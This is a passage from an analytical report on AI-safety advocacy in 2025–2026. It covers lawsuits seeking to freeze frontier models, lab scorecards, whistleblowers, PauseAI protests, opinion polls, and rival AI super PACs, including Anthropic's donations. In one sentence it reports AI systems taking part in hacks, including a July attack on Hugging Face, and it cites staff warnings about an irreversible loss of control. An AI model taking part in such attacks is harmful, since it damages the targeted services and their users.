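Public Citizen filed its suit in San Francisco with the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX AI division. The nonprofits want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best.

The plaintiffs argue, using evidence that came mostly from company executives, that the companies admit the danger and continue anyway. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the plaintiffs cite OpenAI's description of the July attack as a "warning shot". They also cite a filing to the US financial regulator, made two days before the suit, in which Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

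The nonprofits also have to show that the companies harmed them. California's unfair competition law lets private groups sue only if they have lost money or property, a condition the attorney general doesn't have to meet. This is probably why, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports, the four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat.

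Bonta sued four days later under the same law, but the nonprofits' suit probably did not cause his. His investigation had begun in September, and he asked for safer testing rather than a freeze. No court had ruled on either case by mid-November.

In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Pusateri then said that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The filing may have added to the pressure, but break-ins over the summer had already given OpenAI enough reason to pause.

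### Company scorecards

Some groups try to influence AI companies without going to court by publishing scorecards that investors, journalists and job applicants can use to compare the companies. AI Lab Watch scored companies on practices such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting their models from theft. SaferAI gives companies percentage scores for how well they identify, assess and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute has independent experts give companies letter grades in areas that include current harms, safety frameworks and plans for controlling very advanced systems.

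All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company can improve its score by describing its practices better. Better descriptions help outsiders somewhat, but they don't necessarily make a model safer. New laws also push companies to publish the same things, so a rising grade isn't evidence that the scorecard caused the rise.

In May 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that Musk's company xAI had missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework. xAI published one in August, but it had also just signed the safety chapter of the European code of practice, which requires such a framework. It is therefore unclear whether the watchdog's criticism prompted the publication.

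A scorecard publisher could test its influence by adding new criteria in stages. If companies improved on a criterion soon after it was added, but not on similar practices that weren't yet scored, the scorecard probably had some influence. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the test could detect only a large effect.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal information that scorecards and system cards leave out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had refused to sign. Within days Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promise or take their shares.

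This is the clearest case here of outside exposure changing a company's conduct. OpenAI acted immediately. Altman responded publicly to the report, and the company dropped the terms the report had criticised. The recent resignations of several senior safety staff added to the pressure, but they alone would not have revealed the contracts to OpenAI's critics. The change made it easier for people to speak, though it did not itself make any model safer.

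Former employees have since spoken more openly. Bonta's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI staff about an irreversible loss of control. The 15 attorneys general demanded that OpenAI not punish anyone for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. Neither document shows that a support group such as LASST's defence fund helped these people come forward.

Such groups also have good reason to keep their clients' names private, so their successes may never appear in any public count. An anonymous survey could ask AI company staff whether they had ever kept quiet about a danger because they couldn't afford a lawyer. If many had, paying for more lawyers would probably uncover more dangers than hiring more people to read system cards.

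## Protest, public opinion and election spending on AI

Lawyers and lobbyists can work without much public support, but protest groups such as PauseAI depend on it. Their protests are still small, though public concern about AI is much more widespread. In 2026, both supporters and opponents of AI regulation spent tens of millions of dollars on American elections.

### Marches, letters and videos

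As of early 2025, PauseAI's British branch had never drawn 50 people to a protest. In February 2026 it marched past AI company offices in London with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on harms AI already causes. PauseAI estimated the crowd at 300 and Pull the Plug at 500, with about half from each group. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office the next month drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer.

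PauseAI UK has about 100 volunteers who turn up fairly reliably when asked, and about 20 who work behind the scenes for more than three hours a month. It wants 10,000 volunteers who each give five hours a month. Its director estimates the chance of reaching that goal before AI transforms the world at about 20 percent with the present staff and 50 percent with a staff of ten. Few groups estimate so explicitly what extra staff would achieve, but these figures are guesses by the person who would hire the extra staff.

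Protest turnout seems to depend on organising. The director says a February 2025 protest was unusually small because he had little time to prepare it, and that attendance has always depended on how much work went in. More organisers would therefore probably make protests bigger, though that may not change any laws.

Organisers' descriptions of their work can also make it sound larger than it was. PauseAI UK held a screening in Parliament of a documentary about SB 1047 to inform MPs and peers about AI legislation. When a reader asked about attendance, the director said two MPs, one peer and four or five staff had come.

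One of its open letters may have influenced Google. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed the letter, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access. A few months later Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but outsiders can't tell whether Google would have given access anyway.

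In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Companies need their engineers, so employees have leverage that marchers lack. But the letter's effect is as hard to judge as that of the Google letter in 2018.

Other campaigns pay or train online creators to talk about AI risk. The Frame Fellowship, for example, is an eight-week programme for people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Another programme recruited dozens of creators and measured its success in views per dollar, which doesn't measure what viewers did next. If one viewer in 10,000 called their representative, a video with five million American views would produce 500 calls, or about one for each member of the House. A campaign would need to count calls to know whether it had achieved that.

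The evidence that protests affect votes comes mainly from studies of other movements, such as the study of rain at Tea Party rallies. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements, has sought money to test messages about AI risk on about 1,500 people. Such experiments could help organisers choose their words, but they wouldn't show whether legislators respond to protesters.

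### What Americans think about AI

Small changes in a poll's wording can greatly change the answers, so the best evidence of a trend comes from asking the same question repeatedly. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023, then was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025.

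The jump in public concern came within a year of ChatGPT's release, when PauseAI and ControlAI had barely started. Over the next two years, the number of advocates grew quickly while the share of Americans who were worried hardly moved. This is evidence that campaigning had not made the public more anxious by 2025, although it may have kept concern from fading or changed what people wanted done about AI.

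A repeated British survey found growing support for regulation. Transformer reports that 62 percent of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023 that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 72 percent said so in its next survey. In the United States, 80 percent of people favoured AI safety even if it slowed development, according to a 2025 Gallup poll cited by NOTUS, a Washington news site.

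By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become a serious political issue. Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Neither result can extend Pew's series, because the questions were different and exit polls cover only voters. The second question also combines AI with data centres, so its result doesn't distinguish voters angry about a local data centre from those who fear losing control of AI.

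### Why concern and campaigning rose together

Campaigners were not the only people or events drawing attention to AI in 2026. The shift in opinion had at least four other possible causes:

- Companies were building data centres near people's homes. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, reports Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.
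- AI systems took part in a series of hacks, including the July attack on Hugging Face.
- People feared for their jobs. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes growing public anger over AI's threat to employment.
- Election groups paid for advertisements about AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) argues that the industry's own spending made the technology more visible to voters.

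Each of these could also have helped the campaigns grow. A hack that frightens voters may bring volunteers to PauseAI and donations to candidates who favour regulation. Protests and public concern would then rise together even if no protest had changed anyone's mind.

PauseAI UK expects to grow as more people become worried about AI. It believes that progress in AI will cause most of that worry, and it concentrates on organising people who are already worried. If it is right, the protests are mostly a result of public concern. PauseAI could still be useful, because worried people who never call a politician have little influence, but polls on concern would be the wrong way to measure its work.

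A creator campaign could get better evidence by advertising its videos in randomly chosen cities. If congressional offices in those cities then received more calls about AI than offices elsewhere, the videos would probably be the cause.

### Joining forces over jobs and data centres

Relatively few people who worry about AI worry mainly about extinction. Transformer reports that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic. Safety campaigners therefore disagree about whether to ally with people who are mainly concerned about jobs or data centres.

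In a 2025 report, Social Change Lab favours a broader movement. It describes most AI advocacy as "insider-focused" and slow, and argues that movements may suit a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that climate campaigners benefit from using many tactics towards the overall goal of limiting warming. She wasn't sure that groups worried about AI could agree on such a goal, but suggested that they meet regularly to look for one.

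Rogers also pointed to Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks annoyed the public. In its research, Social Change Lab credits the roadblocks with drawing attention to home insulation, after which moderate groups made progress. This may be a case of the radical flank effect. Social Change Lab works to inform the movements it studies, so it has some stake in finding that they succeed.

An article from the organisation in Waging Nonviolence (2025) shows how easily a writer can credit a protest with something it didn't do. It describes the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom a facial recognition system in Detroit had misidentified, as a rallying point that let activists force cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

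Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First makes the political case for an alliance. He argues that Congress will eventually pass laws on AI and that organised voters will decide what is in them. He thinks few people will march against extinction, but many will march over jobs, surveillance and children. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that issue.

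Anton Leicht expects such a movement to stop focusing on the worst risks and press for popular but poor policies, such as halting data-centre construction. He also fears that safety experts would lose the credibility that gets them heard now. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, says safety researchers and other critics of AI can't agree even on the facts about data centres' water use.

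The November results offer some support to both sides. Voters showed far more enthusiasm for local action against data centres than any safety group has produced for testing AI models. But turning away a data centre doesn't make the models safer, and the developer can often build elsewhere. On the other hand, voters elected Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado to Congress, who had both written state AI laws. Leicht's fear would look less justified if anger about data centres had helped elect people like them who then passed safety laws.

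The London march was an early attempt at an alliance. It had the support of Global Action Plan, a charity that coordinated several data-centre protests around Britain the same weekend, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The people Transformer's reporter met at the march hadn't been following that week's news about AI companies, which suggests the organisers had reached beyond their usual audience.

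A bigger movement is also harder to control. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Sherman lost his job at the Center for AI Safety about two weeks after starting, when recordings emerged in which he called burning down AI labs the proper reaction to the AI race. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down.

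### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Public First started some months after it, to oppose it and support stricter safeguards. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. NDTV Profit gives these results for the midterms:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
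| Position | Stricter safeguards | Lighter national rules |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Share who won | 59% | 85% |

The spending totals are provisional, and Public First's comes from the group itself. Committees had until early December to file the federal reports that cover election day. In its previous filing, Leading the Future's main committee reported receiving $75.98 million and paying out $52.16 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. About $47 million of the payments went to other committees, so adding these transfers to the recipients' spending would count the same money twice.

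Stan cites a tracker that found $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races, less than the $117 million in the table. The tracker leaves out state races, such as the Florida governor's race, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. Public First's own total may also include advertising or running costs that the tracker doesn't count.

### Winning candidates and the effect of money

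A committee can get a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A committee that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 percent chance of winning, and eight who each had a 40 percent chance, could expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its spending had no effect.

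National opinion also moved strongly towards the Democrats. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, so a network with more Republicans in close seats would have had a worse record however well it spent its money. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, reported that 10 of Public First's 11 candidates had won by the middle of the year. Those contests were mainly primaries, and most of the candidates still had to face the other party in November.

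The industry's biggest general-election defeat was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that the money arrived in the final weeks, as the seat began to look vulnerable. Graham might have lost by more without the money, or the connection with AI companies might have lost her votes.

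Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that primaries, where voters often don't know the candidates, are a more promising place to spend. Leading the Future apparently reasoned the same way. It put $27.38 million into primaries, expecting to make candidates better known and influence their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

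A winning candidate may still disagree with the group that paid for the advertisements. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that three Democrats the group endorsed in May had all called for AI regulation. Leading the Future may still have bought access to these politicians. Access is especially useful to a group that wants to stop or weaken a bill, since a bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate.

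The threat of spending can also affect politicians whom neither network ever attacks. Molly White, who researches the technology industry, told WKAR in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* that the winning side would use its victories to threaten other candidates. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, says his group exists partly to remove the fear this creates. Because election results can't measure this influence, researchers would have to compare what legislators said and proposed about AI before and after a colleague came under attack, and look for bills that their sponsors quietly dropped.

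### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan and came second to Micah Lasher in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks in federal records, a little less than the $23 million these figures add up to. A separate committee funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency investor, spent nearly $2 million on Bores.

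In the simplest contest model, the spending would have given Bores about a 65 percent chance of winning. His defeat can't disprove that model, because a candidate with that chance loses about one time in three. The defeat is also weak evidence about whether the attacks worked, since he may have lost because of them or because Lasher was the stronger candidate for other reasons.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supported the RAISE Act, argues that the attacks helped Bores. Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling below 10 percent before Leading the Future became involved and finished within a few thousand votes of victory. WKAR also judged, before the vote, that the heavy advertising had mainly made Bores better known. But the $15 million spent in his favour or ordinary campaigning could also explain his rise. Polls taken between the first attacks and Public First's main spending might separate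 the effects of the two if the gap was long enough.

Leading the Future gained little on policy from the result, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a halt to data-centre construction. For the same reason, a victory for Bores would have changed few votes in Congress, though he might have used his experience to write better bills. $15 million would pay for 75 advocates for a year at $200,000 each, almost as many as the 79 full-time equivalents in McAleese's worldwide count of advocacy groups. Public First would have a strong case that the race was a better use of the money only if it could show that the fight discouraged attacks on other candidates.

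Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group raised $20 million in the last ten days of June. Its organisers attributed this to a backlash against attacks like those on Bores. A large attack by one side thus seems to have increased the resources of the side that favours regulation, as Baumgartner and colleagues would expect.

It also turned some OpenAI employees against their president's donations. Greg Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. After heavy criticism from staff, he told them he no longer intended to, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. This is clearer evidence of employees' influence than any count of signatures, because they objected to a particular plan and Brockman dropped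 it. But by then the group also had a public-relations problem, which Brockman might have wanted to avoid anyway.

Not all other candidates took Bores's defeat as a warning. Republican Doug Fiefia, who had refused to drop an AI transparency bill despite White House pressure, won his Utah state Senate race the same night. As of July, candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

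### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First's super PACs, campaigns for rules that Anthropic would have to follow, and Anthropic is one of its largest donors. When the group announced at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, Anthropic had given $20 million, or a quarter. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which would bring the total to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to at most 40 percent. Scripps News reported that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic, which appears too high.

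Anthropic did not let the group spend either gift on elections, and says the money was only for public education and policy work (Anthropic, 2026). This limit was not public at first, and Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* and several other news reports presented the first gift in February as help for candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the limit only when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors.

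The misunderstanding probably helped Public First. Politicians may have been more willing to support regulation if they thought a rich company would defend them at the next election, and other donors may have been more willing to give.

The restriction also separates Anthropic from the elections less than it seems to. US tax rules don't allow a nonprofit of this type to make election campaigning its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money that way. Anthropic's payments for public education therefore let the group spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. People at Anthropic also gave directly to the election side. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC. Other employees gave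 $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

Some critics see little difference between the two networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats the money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's leaders and investors, over $180 million in total, as one effort by a few rich companies and people to choose their own regulators. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that other critics think Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US objects to treating any AI company as one of the "good guys" because they are all in the same race.

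Supporters of regulation have also criticised Public First Action for secrecy. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that at least $5.5 million had passed from anonymous donors through the nonprofit to its super PACs. Public First Action lists transparency among its main demands on AI companies. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave one of the super PACs $500,000 under his own name, said the arrangement seemed "pretty standard".

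Anthropic answers that its concern about safety is sincere, and that when it first donated to Public First Action, few organised groups existed to counter the well-funded opponents of regulation. It has also proposed some demanding rules for itself, including independent tests and a government power to block dangerous models. Without Anthropic's money, Public First Action would have had much less to spend on education and policy work, and some other donors might have stayed away.

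We can't infer the real motive from these donations, because a company that feared catastrophe would support mandatory testing, but so might a company that could afford the tests more easily than its smaller competitors. It is more useful to check whether Public First Action has ever campaigned for something Anthropic opposed. For example, a group that gets up to 40 percent of its money from Anthropic would risk a great deal by supporting Public Citizen's lawsuit to stop Anthropic and its competitors from developing more capable systems, whereas PauseAI would risk much less.
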